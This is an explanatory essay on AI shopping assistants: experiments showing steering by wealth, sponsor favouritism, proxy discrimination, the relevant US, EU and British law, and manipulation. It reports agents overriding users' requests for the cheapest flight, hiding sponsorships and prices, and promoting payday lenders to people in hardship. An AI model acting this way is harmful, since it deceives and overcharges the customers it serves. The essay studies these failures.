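Steering can also be good service. Someone who searches for "router" may want a woodworking tool or a Wi-Fi device, and a shop that knows which can save them time. Most cases combine this kind of help with getting customers to pay more. *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* (2023) describes steering as part value creation and part value extraction, and notes that it becomes more like personalised pricing as the products become more alike. If the Pro battery lasts longer and A's customers would willingly pay $15 for that, then $15 of the $20 difference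 pays for the longer life and $5 is markup. If the batteries are identical, all $20 is markup.

*FTC Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (US Federal Trade Commission staff, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a shop works out that a customer is a new parent and puts the higher-priced baby thermometers on the first page of results. If the parent has chosen fast delivery for infant formula, the shop may also guess that they are in a hurry and care less about price. Showing the expensive thermometers first is mostly a way to get the parent to pay more, since they are no more useful to a new parent in a hurry.

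### Agents that pick dearer products for richer users

An AI assistant may steer customers toward different options based on their wealth even if nobody tells it to sell anything. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that worked for the buyer. They had access to the user's profile or inbox, and their instructions were neutral and didn't mention selling. In about 325,000 trials, 13 models recommended flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes in computer science.

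Each of the three domains had a fixed catalogue of 200 options with fixed prices. The flights, all from Denver to Chicago, cost between $91 and $883. The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, one for each combination of five traits: rich or struggling, in a senior or an entry-level job, healthy or chronically ill, with a settled or a disrupted life, and from a rich or a poor neighbourhood. All the users made the same requests, so the researchers could compare the 16 rich users with 16 struggling users who matched them on the other four traits.

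The discrimination gap is

Δ = E[p(r) | rich] − E[p(r) | poor]

Here *r* is the list of five options the agent recommends, p(r) is their average price, and E is the average over trials. The table gives the gaps when the agent could look up all five traits. A dash marks results that the researchers excluded because the model invented too many catalogue entries.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
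|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 | $2,322 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 | $2,872 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
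| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $124 | $2,647 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to the rich users in every domain with usable results. The gaps are large for a flight that can cost as little as $91, but the contrast between the users was also extreme. In the inbox version of the test, the rich user's tax email shows $847,000 in capital gains, and the poor user's shows $31,400 in wages. Most real customers fall in between. The users were also simulated and nobody bought anything, so the gaps are in what the models recommended, not in what customers spent.

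The agents mostly upsold rich users rather than economising for poor ones. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, they recommended flights that cost $85 more to rich users and $51 less to poor users. For insurance, the differences were $172 more and $14 less per month. The imbalance was greatest when users expressed no preference about price. Recommendations to rich users then moved up 36 percentile points in the catalogue's price ranking, while those to poor users moved down about 2, which could be chance. Doctoral programmes showed the opposite pattern, with recommendations moving further down for poor users than up for rich ones. The imbalance may have an innocent explanation, which is that agents with no information already pick fairly cheap options, leaving little room to go lower.

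Larger models did not treat users more equally. GPT-5's flight gap was eight times that of GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in its family. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials, so a lack of information doesn't explain its smaller gap. Qwen3.5-9B looked them up in 95% of trials and produced a gap ten times as wide as GPT-5-nano's. A model can evidently detect that a user is rich without spending more of the user's money, which suggests that developers could train models not to spend more even where they can't prevent them from detecting wealth.

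When the agents could read the user's ten emails instead of a profile, the average flight gap was about a third as large. Subject lines alone produced no gap. Some models showed larger gaps with access to fewer emails. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $248 after two emails and $59 with access to all ten. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that later emails dilute the signal from the financial ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, it opened the two about money in 97% of trials.

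### Filling a gap and overriding an aim

When a user says only "find me a flight", the agent has to guess how much they would pay for comfort, and wealth is a reasonable clue. The rich users' extra money bought them things like direct flights, better airlines and better cabins, and many of them might have chosen the same flights themselves. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that a price gap in this situation doesn't show whether anyone is worse off.

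A user who asks for the cheapest flight has told the agent what they want. If the agent still recommends a more expensive one because the user is rich, it overrides that request and can't justify the recommendation as a guess about the user's taste.

When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor users, although the same $91 ticket was available to all of them. The gaps for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were only $21 and $20. Each figure is an average over five flights, so a single flight that costs $100 more would produce a $20 gap. Gemini's $208 gap means that the rich user's five flights cost $1,040 more in total. The agents rarely admitted that they had weighed price against anything else, and in most cases they didn't mention that a cheaper flight existed.

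These results change which model looks worst. Claude Opus 4.8 has the widest flight gap in the table, but that gap is an average over all kinds of request, and most of it must come from users who asked for comfort or expressed no preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a narrower average gap but does much worse with users who said what they wanted.

Asking for a flight under $200 worked better than asking for the cheapest one. The gap nearly vanished for most of the capable models, though again not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is partly because the cheapest flight cost $91, so an agent that respects the limit can't produce a gap of more than $109. Priyanshu and colleagues also suggest that an agent may read "cheapest" as the cheapest flight suitable for someone with this much money, which it can't do with a $200 limit.

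### Hiding one trait at a time

A developer might try to prevent steering by withholding sensitive data from the agent. Priyanshu and colleagues tested this by hiding one trait and leaving the other four available. The table shows the insurance gap, in dollars per month, for three of the models.

| Hidden trait | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 284 | 217 |
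| Finances | −14 | −9 | −3 |
| Employment | 171 | 317 | 246 |
| Health | 126 | 323 | 219 |
| Life events | 124 | 287 | 232 |
| Neighbourhood | 131 | 317 | 236 |

Hiding the user's job widened the gap, by 40% for GPT-5.5. The effect is probably real, because the gap widened for 12 of the 13 models on both flights and insurance. The likely reason is that an agent with less information about the user gives more weight to the finances it can still see.

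The experiment's design nearly guarantees that hiding finances will appear to solve the problem. Half of the 16 rich users have senior jobs and half have entry-level ones, and the same is true of the 16 poor users. An agent that can't see finances and guesses wealth from the job will therefore be wrong as often as it is right, and its guesses will cancel out in the average. Outside the experiment, executives with houses in expensive neighbourhoods usually are rich, so an agent could reproduce much of the gap by using either the job or the neighbourhood. The result does show that the agents were responding to wealth itself and not to one of the other four traits, but not that deleting an income field would stop a real assistant from steering.

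### When the operator favours a sponsor

The agents in those trials served only the user, but a shop's assistant also has instructions from its operator. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight booking site. The operator asked them to favour three sponsoring airlines but didn't require it. A simulated customer needed to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the assistant could choose between two economy flights. The sponsor's flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699, so the sponsor's was typically about twice as expensive.

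Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsor's flight more than half the time. Across all 23 models, the average recommendation rate was 64.1% of trials for high-status customers and 48.6% for low-status customers.

The researchers indicated status mainly through the customer's job. High-status customers included a neurosurgeon and a partner at a consulting firm, while low-status ones included a warehouse worker and a working single parent. But the high-status customers were also travelling for a concert, a retreat or a holiday, and the low-status ones had an urgent problem at home or a relative who needed care. Some of the 15.5-point difference may therefore come from the purpose of the trip.

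Neither this experiment nor the one by Priyanshu and colleagues varied age, sex or race, so they can't show that assistants steer customers by those traits. Assistants might do so in other settings. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) found that three small open models suggested different universities and courses to simulated students depending on the students' stated gender, nationality and economic class.

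Asking the models to reason before answering made them 17.5 percentage points more likely to recommend the sponsor's flight to high-status customers. For low-status customers the rate fell by 9 points, but that change could be due to chance. The models may be using some of the extra reasoning to consider what the customer can afford.

A further test supports this reading. Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the customer had and what commission the site would earn, and fitted the answers to

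log-odds of recommending the sponsor = α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁

*c*₁ is the sponsor's fare, *c*₀ the cheaper fare, *w* the customer's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The first fraction is the negative of the extra cost as a share of the customer's wealth. An extra $750 is 15% of $5,000 but less than 0.4% of $200,000. A large β means the model is less likely to recommend the sponsor's fare when that share is large, and a large γ means its recommendations depend strongly on the site's earnings. α is the model's tendency to favour the sponsor regardless of either. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission.

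*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on GPT-3.5, an old model. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points. The model seems to have treated the higher fare as acceptable as long as the customer could afford it, which is roughly how a seller sets prices by willingness to pay.

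However, the models sometimes recommended the sponsor's flight to customers who couldn't afford it. They did so in an average of 21.4% of trials when customers could afford only the cheaper flight, and 31.5% when customers could afford neither.

### Hidden sponsors and harmful loans

Wu and colleagues also tested how the models responded to a customer who asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsor's flight anyway. Mentioning an alternative isn't wrong in itself, and a customer might welcome a better one, but this one cost about twice as much. On average, the models didn't disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the replies that mentioned the flight, and they left out or obscured its price in 21%. These omissions misled customers, though Wu and colleagues found no false statements about fares, flight times or stops.

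The 65% figure is less reliable than it looks because another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each reply disclosed the sponsorship. Maier and colleagues ran the same test on other models and had three language models judge the same 1,000 replies. Two found concealed sponsorship in about a third of the replies, while the other found it in 5%.

The most worrying result concerns payday loans, which are small, very expensive loans to people who need cash at once. Simulated customers who couldn't afford expenses such as rent or a brother's insulin asked the assistant what to do. The assistant had instructions to promote two payday lenders when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested promoted the lenders at least 60% of the time. The tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, did so in at most 1% of trials, so a model can receive such an instruction and conclude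 that its condition isn't met. Whether an assistant may use a customer's hardship to sell at all is a broader question than steering.

### The replication and the comparison table

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open models, which anyone can download, and two OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsor's flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. All ten open models recommended it more often to high-status customers. The difference was statistically significant for only three of them individually, but if status had no effect, all ten would show a difference in the same direction only about once in 500 tries. But the replication reused the original customers, so it has the same problem with their reasons for travelling.

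The twelve models also promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials for the open models and all 200 for OpenAI's. Maier and colleagues counted these by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", which would also count a reply that warned against a payday lender. They checked 30 replies and put the error rate below 2%, but that sample is too small to support the estimate. Even if none of the 30 were wrong, the true error rate could be around 10%. The models' rate of promoting payday lenders would still be very high after correcting for an error of that size.

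Unlike the original, the replication included a customer who pushes back. Maier and colleagues added one of four short requests to the customer's message in the flight test.

| What the customer added | Sponsor recommended, open models | Sponsor recommended, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
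| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request almost eliminated the effect. These figures are more reliable than the ones on concealment. The three judges' estimates of how often the open models initially favoured the sponsor ranged from 47% to 71%, but all three were below 2% once the customer had asked for a table.

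The study's title credits the table, but the request also includes an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. The version with that rule and no table did nearly as well on the open models, so most of the benefit seems to come from the customer stating an aim. Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show that stating an aim isn't always enough, but Maier and colleagues didn't test that model. Their task was also easier, because their assistants were shown two flights, while Priyanshu's agents had to search 200.

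Operators' instructions corrected the assistants less well than customers' requests did. Maier and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest cut sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while a customer's request for the table cut them to zero. In the original study, the same kind of instruction worked on many models but tended to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini favour the sponsor more. These assistants were still instructed to favour sponsors, which conflicted with acting only in the customer's interest. An operator that wants its customers to get the cheaper flight can leave that instruction out.

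### Harm without a stated aim

In the main flight test, nobody asked for the cheapest ticket, so Wu's assistants were technically filling in a preference the customer hadn't stated. But the two flights were in the same class on the same day, at similar times, and the sponsor's cost at least $500 more. Very few people want to pay $500 extra just to fly with a different airline. When two products are nearly the same, an assistant can assume the customer would rather pay less, and recommending the more expensive one is like recommending the battery in the "Pro" box. The flights in the catalogue that Priyanshu and colleagues used varied in cabin and number of stops, so a difference in what customers are offered when they say "find me a flight" is much harder to judge.

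The difference between groups is also a poor measure of the harm. An assistant that recommends the sponsor's flight to everyone has a gap of zero but overcharges every customer. In Wu's experiment, the sponsor's flight cost about $750 more on average. If every customer took the assistant's advice, high-status customers would overpay by an average of about $481 and low-status customers by about $365. The surgeon would lose more money, but the loss would probably hurt the warehouse worker more. Closing the gap by recommending the sponsor's flight to both groups 64% of the time would raise the low-status customers' average loss to about $481 and save the high-status customers nothing.

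Steering can also hurt the people it sends to the cheap products. In the insurance trials, the rich users got plans with lower deductibles, the amount a patient has to pay before the insurer pays anything. But a poor user with a cheap plan may be unable to pay a large deductible that a rich user could cover from savings, and so may need the more expensive plan more, if they can find a way to afford the premium. The same problem arose with the laptop protection plan. An agent that treats a low income only as a sign that someone wants to spend less will miss this, and nobody can detect the mistake from the price gap, because the cheap recommendation looks like consideration for the customer's budget.

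## Discrimination by proxy

Steering customers by wealth is legal almost everywhere, but the law restricts how sellers may use traits such as race, sex and age. An operator can delete those traits from its data and still treat people of different races, sexes or ages differently, because the remaining data correlates with the deleted traits. Whether that counts as discrimination depends on the definition.

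- Disparate treatment is treating someone less favourably on purpose because of a protected trait. Using a postcode in order to avoid black customers counts, since the postcode is only a disguise.
- Disparate impact is the effect of a rule that doesn't mention the trait but falls harder on one group without a sound justification. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, give the standard American example, a power company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule mostly excluded black employees, and the company couldn't show that a diploma mattered for the job.
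- Proxy discrimination, as defined by Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, is a narrower kind of disparate impact. The neutral data must be useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it reveals the trait.

Prince and Schwarcz illustrate the last definition with a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Its members are more likely than most people to have a family history of these cancers, so the model is using membership as a proxy for genes. Membership probably isn't a proxy for race, even though black applicants bear most of the cost, because it would still predict claims among applicants of the same race.

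Banks that refused to lend in black neighbourhoods, known as redlining, deliberately discriminated by proxy. A model trained on sales records can do it without anyone intending it or noticing.

### Deleting age from the laptop shop's data

Suppose a quarter of the laptop shop's customers are over 65, and 70% of them ask about phone support, compared with 20% of everyone else. The shop has deleted age, but its assistant can see who asks. As before, 30% of older shoppers and 12% of the others accept the protection plan. Out of 1,000 shoppers:

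| | Over 65 | Others | Share who accept the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about phone support | 175 | 150 | 21.7% |
| Don't ask | 75 | 600 | 14.0% |

A pitch is worth making only if the chance of acceptance is above 16%, so the assistant pitches to everyone who asks about phone support and nobody else. As a result, 70% of older shoppers hear the pitch, compared with 20% of other shoppers.

The test is to compare shoppers within each age group. Older shoppers accept 30% of the time whether or not they ask about phone support, and other shoppers accept 12% of the time either way. Once age is known, asking about phone support doesn't help predict who will buy. It seemed to predict buying only because older people make up 54% of those who ask and 11% of those who don't. This is an unusually pure case of proxy discrimination as Prince and Schwarcz define it.

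Per 1,000 shoppers, the shop earns $2,625 from the plan if the assistant knows everyone's age and about $1,388 if it knows only who asked about phone support. If the assistant knew neither, it would pitch to everyone based on the overall acceptance rate of 16.5%, and the shop would earn $375. Knowing who asked about phone support is therefore worth about $1,000 to the shop, all of it because the question reveals something about age.

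Deleting the phone question as well would probably not help for long. Prince and Schwarcz argue that a model without the obvious proxies will use less obvious ones. A chat contains many of these, such as a mention of grandchildren or the model number of an old printer. The agents Priyanshu and colleagues tested likewise kept steering by wealth when the researchers hid any single trait other than finances.

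A model may also act on a trait the customer doesn't have. Luca and colleagues found that all five of their models associated vehicle lift kits and DVD players with men, although women in the data bought them more often. An assistant that adjusts its pitch to the customer's apparent sex would mistake some of these women for men, and a test that compares customers by their actual sex would understate how much the assistant relies on its guess.

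### What age stands in for

Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three reasons a protected trait might predict an outcome, and the reason affects whether better data would end the discrimination.

In the causal case, the trait itself produces the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease is an example, since no other fact about a person would make it irrelevant. In the opaque case, the trait stands in for something nobody can measure well. Young women have fewer car accidents than young men partly because they drive more carefully, and insurers long had no way to measure care directly. In the indirect case, the trait stands in for something measurable that is missing from the model's data. An employer who needs tall workers but has no record of applicants' heights might favour men.

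In the laptop example, the link between age and buying the plan could be indirect or opaque. If older shoppers buy it because nobody at home can fix a laptop, the assistant can ask "Is there someone who could repair it for you?", an advantage over an insurer working from a form. It can then stop relying on age and on phone support. If older shoppers buy because they overestimate the chance of a breakdown or find it hard to say no, no ordinary question would reveal that, and the assistant will keep relying on whatever indicates age.

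Collecting more data therefore helps only sometimes. Prince and Schwarcz warn that it can also give a model a more accurate proxy, and that customers lose some privacy.

### Removing the proxy with statistics

Prince and Schwarcz favour a statistical repair that the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor published in 2011. The shop must put age back into the training data, so that the model learns how much each other fact predicts apart from age. The shop then makes its predictions as if every customer were of average age.

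In the laptop example, the model would estimate a shopper's chance of accepting at 12%, plus 18 percentage points if the shopper is over 65, and asking about phone support would add nothing. A quarter of shoppers are over 65, so everyone's prediction becomes 12 + 0.25 × 18, or 16.5%. The assistant then pitches to everyone, and asking about phone support no longer serves as a proxy for age.

Now suppose the example is the same except that people who ask about phone support do want more help, which makes them 10 percentage points more likely to accept the plan within each age group.

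| | Over 65 | Others | Blind model's prediction | Repaired model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about phone support | 33% | 20% | 27.0% | 23.25% |
| Don't ask | 23% | 10% | 11.4% | 13.25% |

Each age group's overall acceptance rate is the same as before. The model that ignores age estimates a gap of 15.6 points between those who ask and those who don't, of which 10 are real and 5.6 come from age. The repair removes the 5.6 points, but each prediction stays on the same side of the 16% cutoff, so the assistant still pitches to the same people, 70% of older shoppers and 20% of the others. An operator could truthfully say that it had removed the proxy, although no customer would be treated differently.

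The repair also has practical problems. The shop has to ask customers their age, and it learns exactly how much it could gain by using age, which may tempt it to do so deliberately. Prince and Schwarcz doubt that the method is clearly legal in the United States, since it handles protected traits explicitly. The method suits a separate scoring model that selects which customers the assistant pitches to. It would be much harder to apply to a language model that adjusts its wording in response to hints of age, because such a model has no separate input for age to average out.

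### Three tests, and what each allows

Researchers who study fairness in algorithms have proposed many formal tests. Three of them cover most of the disagreement about sales offers.

- Blindness requires only that the seller not use the trait itself.
- Equal offer rates, also called demographic parity, requires P(offer | over 65) = P(offer | others), where P is the share of the group that gets the offer.
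- Equal treatment given legitimate needs requires P(offer | need, over 65) = P(offer | need, others). Older and younger people with the same need must have the same chance of getting the offer.

Suppose a breakdown would be costly enough to make the plan worth $120 for 10% of older shoppers and 20% of younger ones, perhaps because more of the younger ones work on their laptops. Suppose too that asking about phone support, as in the original example, is unrelated to need.

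| Whom the assistant pitches to | Over 65 | Others | Blindness | Equal offer rates | Equal given need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone over 65 | 100% | 0% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Those who ask about phone support | 70% | 20% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Those who need the plan | 10% | 20% | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Blindness allows the phone-support policy, which is the main objection to it. Equal offer rates rules out that policy but also rules out pitching according to need, and this conflict is general. If a share *n* of a group needs the plan, and the assistant pitches to a fraction *a* of those who need it and *b* of those who don't, the group's offer rate is *na* + (1 − *n*)*b*. The gap between two groups is then

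(n₁ − n₂)(a − b)

The gap in pitch rates is zero only if the groups are equally likely to need the plan or the assistant ignores need. If the groups' needs differ, a shop that wants equal rates has to pitch to some people who don't need the plan or skip some who do.

The test based on need looks like the best of the three, but its result depends on what counts as a legitimate need. If the shop could count willingness to buy, the original policy of pitching only to people over 65 would pass. No younger shopper in the example has a 30% chance of accepting, so there would be nobody to compare the older shoppers with. The shop also has to find out who needs the plan, which it can't learn from sales records.

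All three tests can also cover price, wording or persistence instead of the offer. An assistant that mentions the plan once to everybody and then three more times to older shoppers passes when the tests cover offers but fails when they cover persistence. But an assistant that pushes an overpriced plan equally hard on all its customers passes all three.

### Which laws reach a retail offer

Laws differ in the traits they protect, the sales they cover and whether they reach disparate impact.

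| Law | Traits | Sales covered | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1981 (US, 1866) | Race | Contracts of any kind | Not covered |
| Civil Rights Act, Title II (US, 1964) | Race, colour, religion, national origin | Hotels, restaurants and entertainment, but not most shops | Unsettled |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US, 1974) | Race, sex, age, marital status and others | Credit | Excluded by a 2026 rule now in court |
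| Unruh Act (California, 1959) | Race, sex, disability and others | All businesses | Mostly not covered |
| EU directives of 2000 and 2004 | Race and sex | Goods and services | Covered unless justified |
| Equality Act (Britain, 2010) | Race, sex, disability, adult age and others | Goods and services | Covered unless justified |

No general federal law in the United States stops a shop from pitching a warranty only to older customers, or only to women. Race is different, because Section 1981 gives people of every race the same right to make contracts. But a customer suing under it has to prove that the shop would have treated them differently if they were of another race, and courts have often dismissed claims by shoppers who received worse service but could still buy.

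Credit law matters for optional products because shops often sell add-ons together with financing. In 2022, the Federal Trade Commission accused the Napleton group of car dealerships of charging black customers about $99 more for similar add-ons than comparable white customers, and the group settled. The same reasoning could apply to a laptop plan that the shop adds to a customer's monthly financing payments.

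State law can go further. The dating app Tinder charged Californians aged 30 and over more for its premium service, arguing that younger people had less money. A California appeals court ruled in 2018 that customers could sue over this under the Unruh Act, even though the Act doesn't list age. In 1991, the state's supreme court had ruled that the Act does not stop landlords from requiring a minimum income. A California business therefore has more freedom to sort customers by income than by age as a proxy for income.

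According to Prince and Schwarcz, state insurance laws in the United States generally don't recognise disparate impact. A few regimes instead list the only facts an insurer may use. Under the Affordable Care Act, for example, American health insurers may set premiums only by family size, area, age and smoking. Sellers who can't vary prices can still steer customers, and Prince and Schwarcz report that some insurers responded to the restrictions by designing and marketing plans to attract healthy people.

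### Europe and Britain

EU directives ban discrimination by race (since 2000) and by sex (since 2004) in the supply of goods and services. Neither directive covers age, although the laws of individual member states may. The sex directive doesn't apply to the content of advertising, and nobody has settled whether a chatbot's pitch is advertising or part of the service.

The 2004 directive let insurers charge men and women different premiums if statistics supported it. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck that exception down, so a statistical difference between the sexes no longer justifies a different price. The European Commission's later guidance allowed insurers to keep using facts that correlate with sex if those facts are risk factors in their own right. An insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, for example, even though more men drive cars with one.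 This is close to Prince and Schwarcz's diagnostic, which engine power would pass because it still predicts claims among drivers of the same sex, but which the question about phone support would fail.

Britain's Equality Act is the clearest obstacle to the laptop shop's policy, because it protects adults from age discrimination by businesses that sell goods and services. Unusually, it allows a seller to justify even openly age-based treatment if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Cheaper cinema tickets for pensioners, for example, are lawful. Sellers can justify indirect discrimination, the British and European term for disparate impact, in the same way. In employment cases, British courts have held that saving money isn't a sufficient aim by itself. A shop whose only argument was that older people buy more would have a weak defence.

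British courts also treat a perfect proxy as the trait itself. In a 1990 case, a council let people of pension age swim free when that age was 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council did not intend to disadvantage men. Asking about phone support is far from a perfect proxy for age, so an older shopper would have to argue indirect discrimination and show that the policy put older people at a disadvantage, which would be hard if the plan is a good buy.

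These systems offer almost no protection against discrimination based on income. France is a partial exception, because it bans discrimination against people made vulnerable by their economic situation. Elsewhere, a poor customer's best legal argument is usually that treatment based on income disproportionately harms a racial group or one sex, but this argument requires a law that covers disparate impact.

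### Disparate impact in the United States in late 2026

That argument has weakened in the United States. In 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of rules on disparate impact, according to the ABA Banking Journal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers credit law, published a rule in April 2026 stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact. The rule took effect on July 21. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

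The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May, arguing in *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026) that the rule contradicts fifty years of settled law. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while it decides. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027. It predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and that the Court may well side with the bureau.

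According to a briefing on Mondaq (2026), disparate impact remains unlawful under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The briefing advises lenders to check for disparate treatment and proxy discrimination. The rule change doesn't affect a cash sale of a laptop plan, because federal disparate impact law never covered such sales.

After the change, a bureau that looks for direct evidence of intent is unlikely to find any in a credit sales assistant whose model learned a proxy from sales records. Prince and Schwarcz assume that an algorithm's discrimination isn't intentional unless a person builds it in, or knows about it and keeps using the algorithm. On that view, an operator that tests its assistant, finds a 70% to 20% split and does nothing is in a worse legal position than one that never tested. This gives operators a reason not to test, which disparate-impact law used to offset by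 holding them responsible whether or not they tested.

### Audits by race, sex and age

The best-known audit of purchase advice tested GPT-4 and other models that are now outdated. Salinas and colleagues asked the models for advice about named people, using 40 names that Americans strongly associate with one race and sex, and collected 168,000 answers. In one scenario, the user wanted to buy a bicycle, car or house from the named person and asked what to offer first. Given no other information, GPT-4 suggested much lower offers for bicycles and cars when the seller's name sounded black, and lower offers to women than to men for all three items.

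Telling the model more about the item had mixed effects. For houses, the extra detail created a racial gap, and some of GPT-4's answers included the explicit assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Giving a figure for the item's value, such as the car's listing in a price guide, almost eliminated the gaps. The models apparently used stereotypes to estimate the value when the prompt didn't provide it.

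The named person in the audit was the seller, so the audit doesn't show how an assistant treats customers. It does suggest checking for bias in decisions where the assistant has no figure to go by. A shop's catalogue gives the price, but nothing specifies how many times to bring up a warranty, so a stereotype could influence that choice.

Newer work is closer to shopping but less informative. Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026), in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to recommend ten products for each of 15 combinations of race and gender. Words such as "hair", "beard" and "lotion" were typical of the lists for black people, while "headphones" and "smartwatch" were typical of the lists for white people. Even with explicit references to race and gender removed, a simple classifier could tell the lists for other racial groups from those for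 white people 98% of the time. But the prompt told the model to explain why this kind of person would need each product, which encourages stereotypes. The study also had only 225 responses, no prices and no instruction to sell. Its results on gender are hard to use because the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which words went with women and which with men.

Shailya and colleagues tested university advice with a more natural request. The three small models in their study tended to suggest engineering and computer science to men, social sciences to women, and gender studies or social work to transgender students. This is steering by a protected trait, and a student's choice of course matters more than a laptop warranty. Larger models may behave differently.

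Evidence from neighbouring fields is mixed. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) varied sex and age in salary negotiation questions put to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found gender bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tested 24 model configurations on 50 medical cases and found no difference by race or sex that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The models' pain severity ratings were equivalent across groups to within one point, though the results on opioid prescriptions were less precise. The questions were short and structured, with plenty of medical detail. Models may rely less on names when they are given a lot of information about the case, as with the price guide in the older audit.

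No recent audit seems to have tested the situation that matters most here, in which an assistant told to sell offers the same optional product to customers who differ only in race, sex or age. The large steering experiments of 2026 left those traits out. Chang and colleagues varied age but didn't measure whether their agent pushed some customers harder than others.

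## Selling by exploiting a customer's weakness

Audits that compare customers by race, sex or age can miss an assistant that uses any customer's mention of being frightened or short of money to make a sale. Judging that kind of selling requires distinguishing between persuasion, manipulation and exploitation, which people often treat as the same thing.

### Three kinds of influence

Persuasion gives someone reasons. An assistant that truthfully tells a customer "The plan covers spilt drinks and the manufacturer's guarantee doesn't" is persuading, because the customer can check the claim, weigh it and still say no. Manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, and exploitation takes unfair advantage of a person's weakness or bad situation.

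Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that manipulation is hidden influence. For example, they cite journalists' reports that Facebook let advertisers reach teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". An advertisement placed this way can be entirely truthful, but the teenager doesn't know that anybody chose the moment. Their paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) accepts that manipulation can cost people money but argues that the deeper harm is to people's control over their own decisions.

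Some philosophers dispute that manipulation has to be hidden, since a guilt trip is usually obvious to its target and often works anyway. They count influence as manipulative when the influencer doesn't care whether it gives the other person good reasons, a description that fits an assistant trained only to make sales.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found that definitions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Intent is the hardest of these to apply to a sales assistant, because the assistant could learn from past chats that nervous people buy when it mentions breakdowns, even if nobody at the shop planned this. Carroll and colleagues concluded that, without an agreed definition or reliable measurements, nobody could rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people against their designers' wishes.

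*Exploitation* (Wertheimer and Zwolinski, 2001) defines exploiting people as taking unfair advantage of them. Philosophers still disagree about what "unfair" means here. Alan Wertheimer proposed comparing the price with the one a competitive market would produce. By that standard, a deal can be exploitative even if both sides agree to it and both gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether the unfairness lies in the terms of the deal, in how the parties reached it, or in both.

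### A buyer who gains and still overpays

In the laptop example, the customer who needed the machine for work and the one who couldn't borrow for a repair each paid $120 for a plan worth $126 to them, so each came out $6 ahead. If the assistant told them the true odds and didn't rush them, it didn't manipulate either of them, and both would make the same choice again.

But the plan's repairs cost the shop only $45. If several shops competed to sell the plan to well-informed customers, the price might fall to $60, and each customer would come out $66 ahead instead of $6. By Wertheimer's standard, the shop's actual customers paid $60 too much for the plan, even though they benefited from it.

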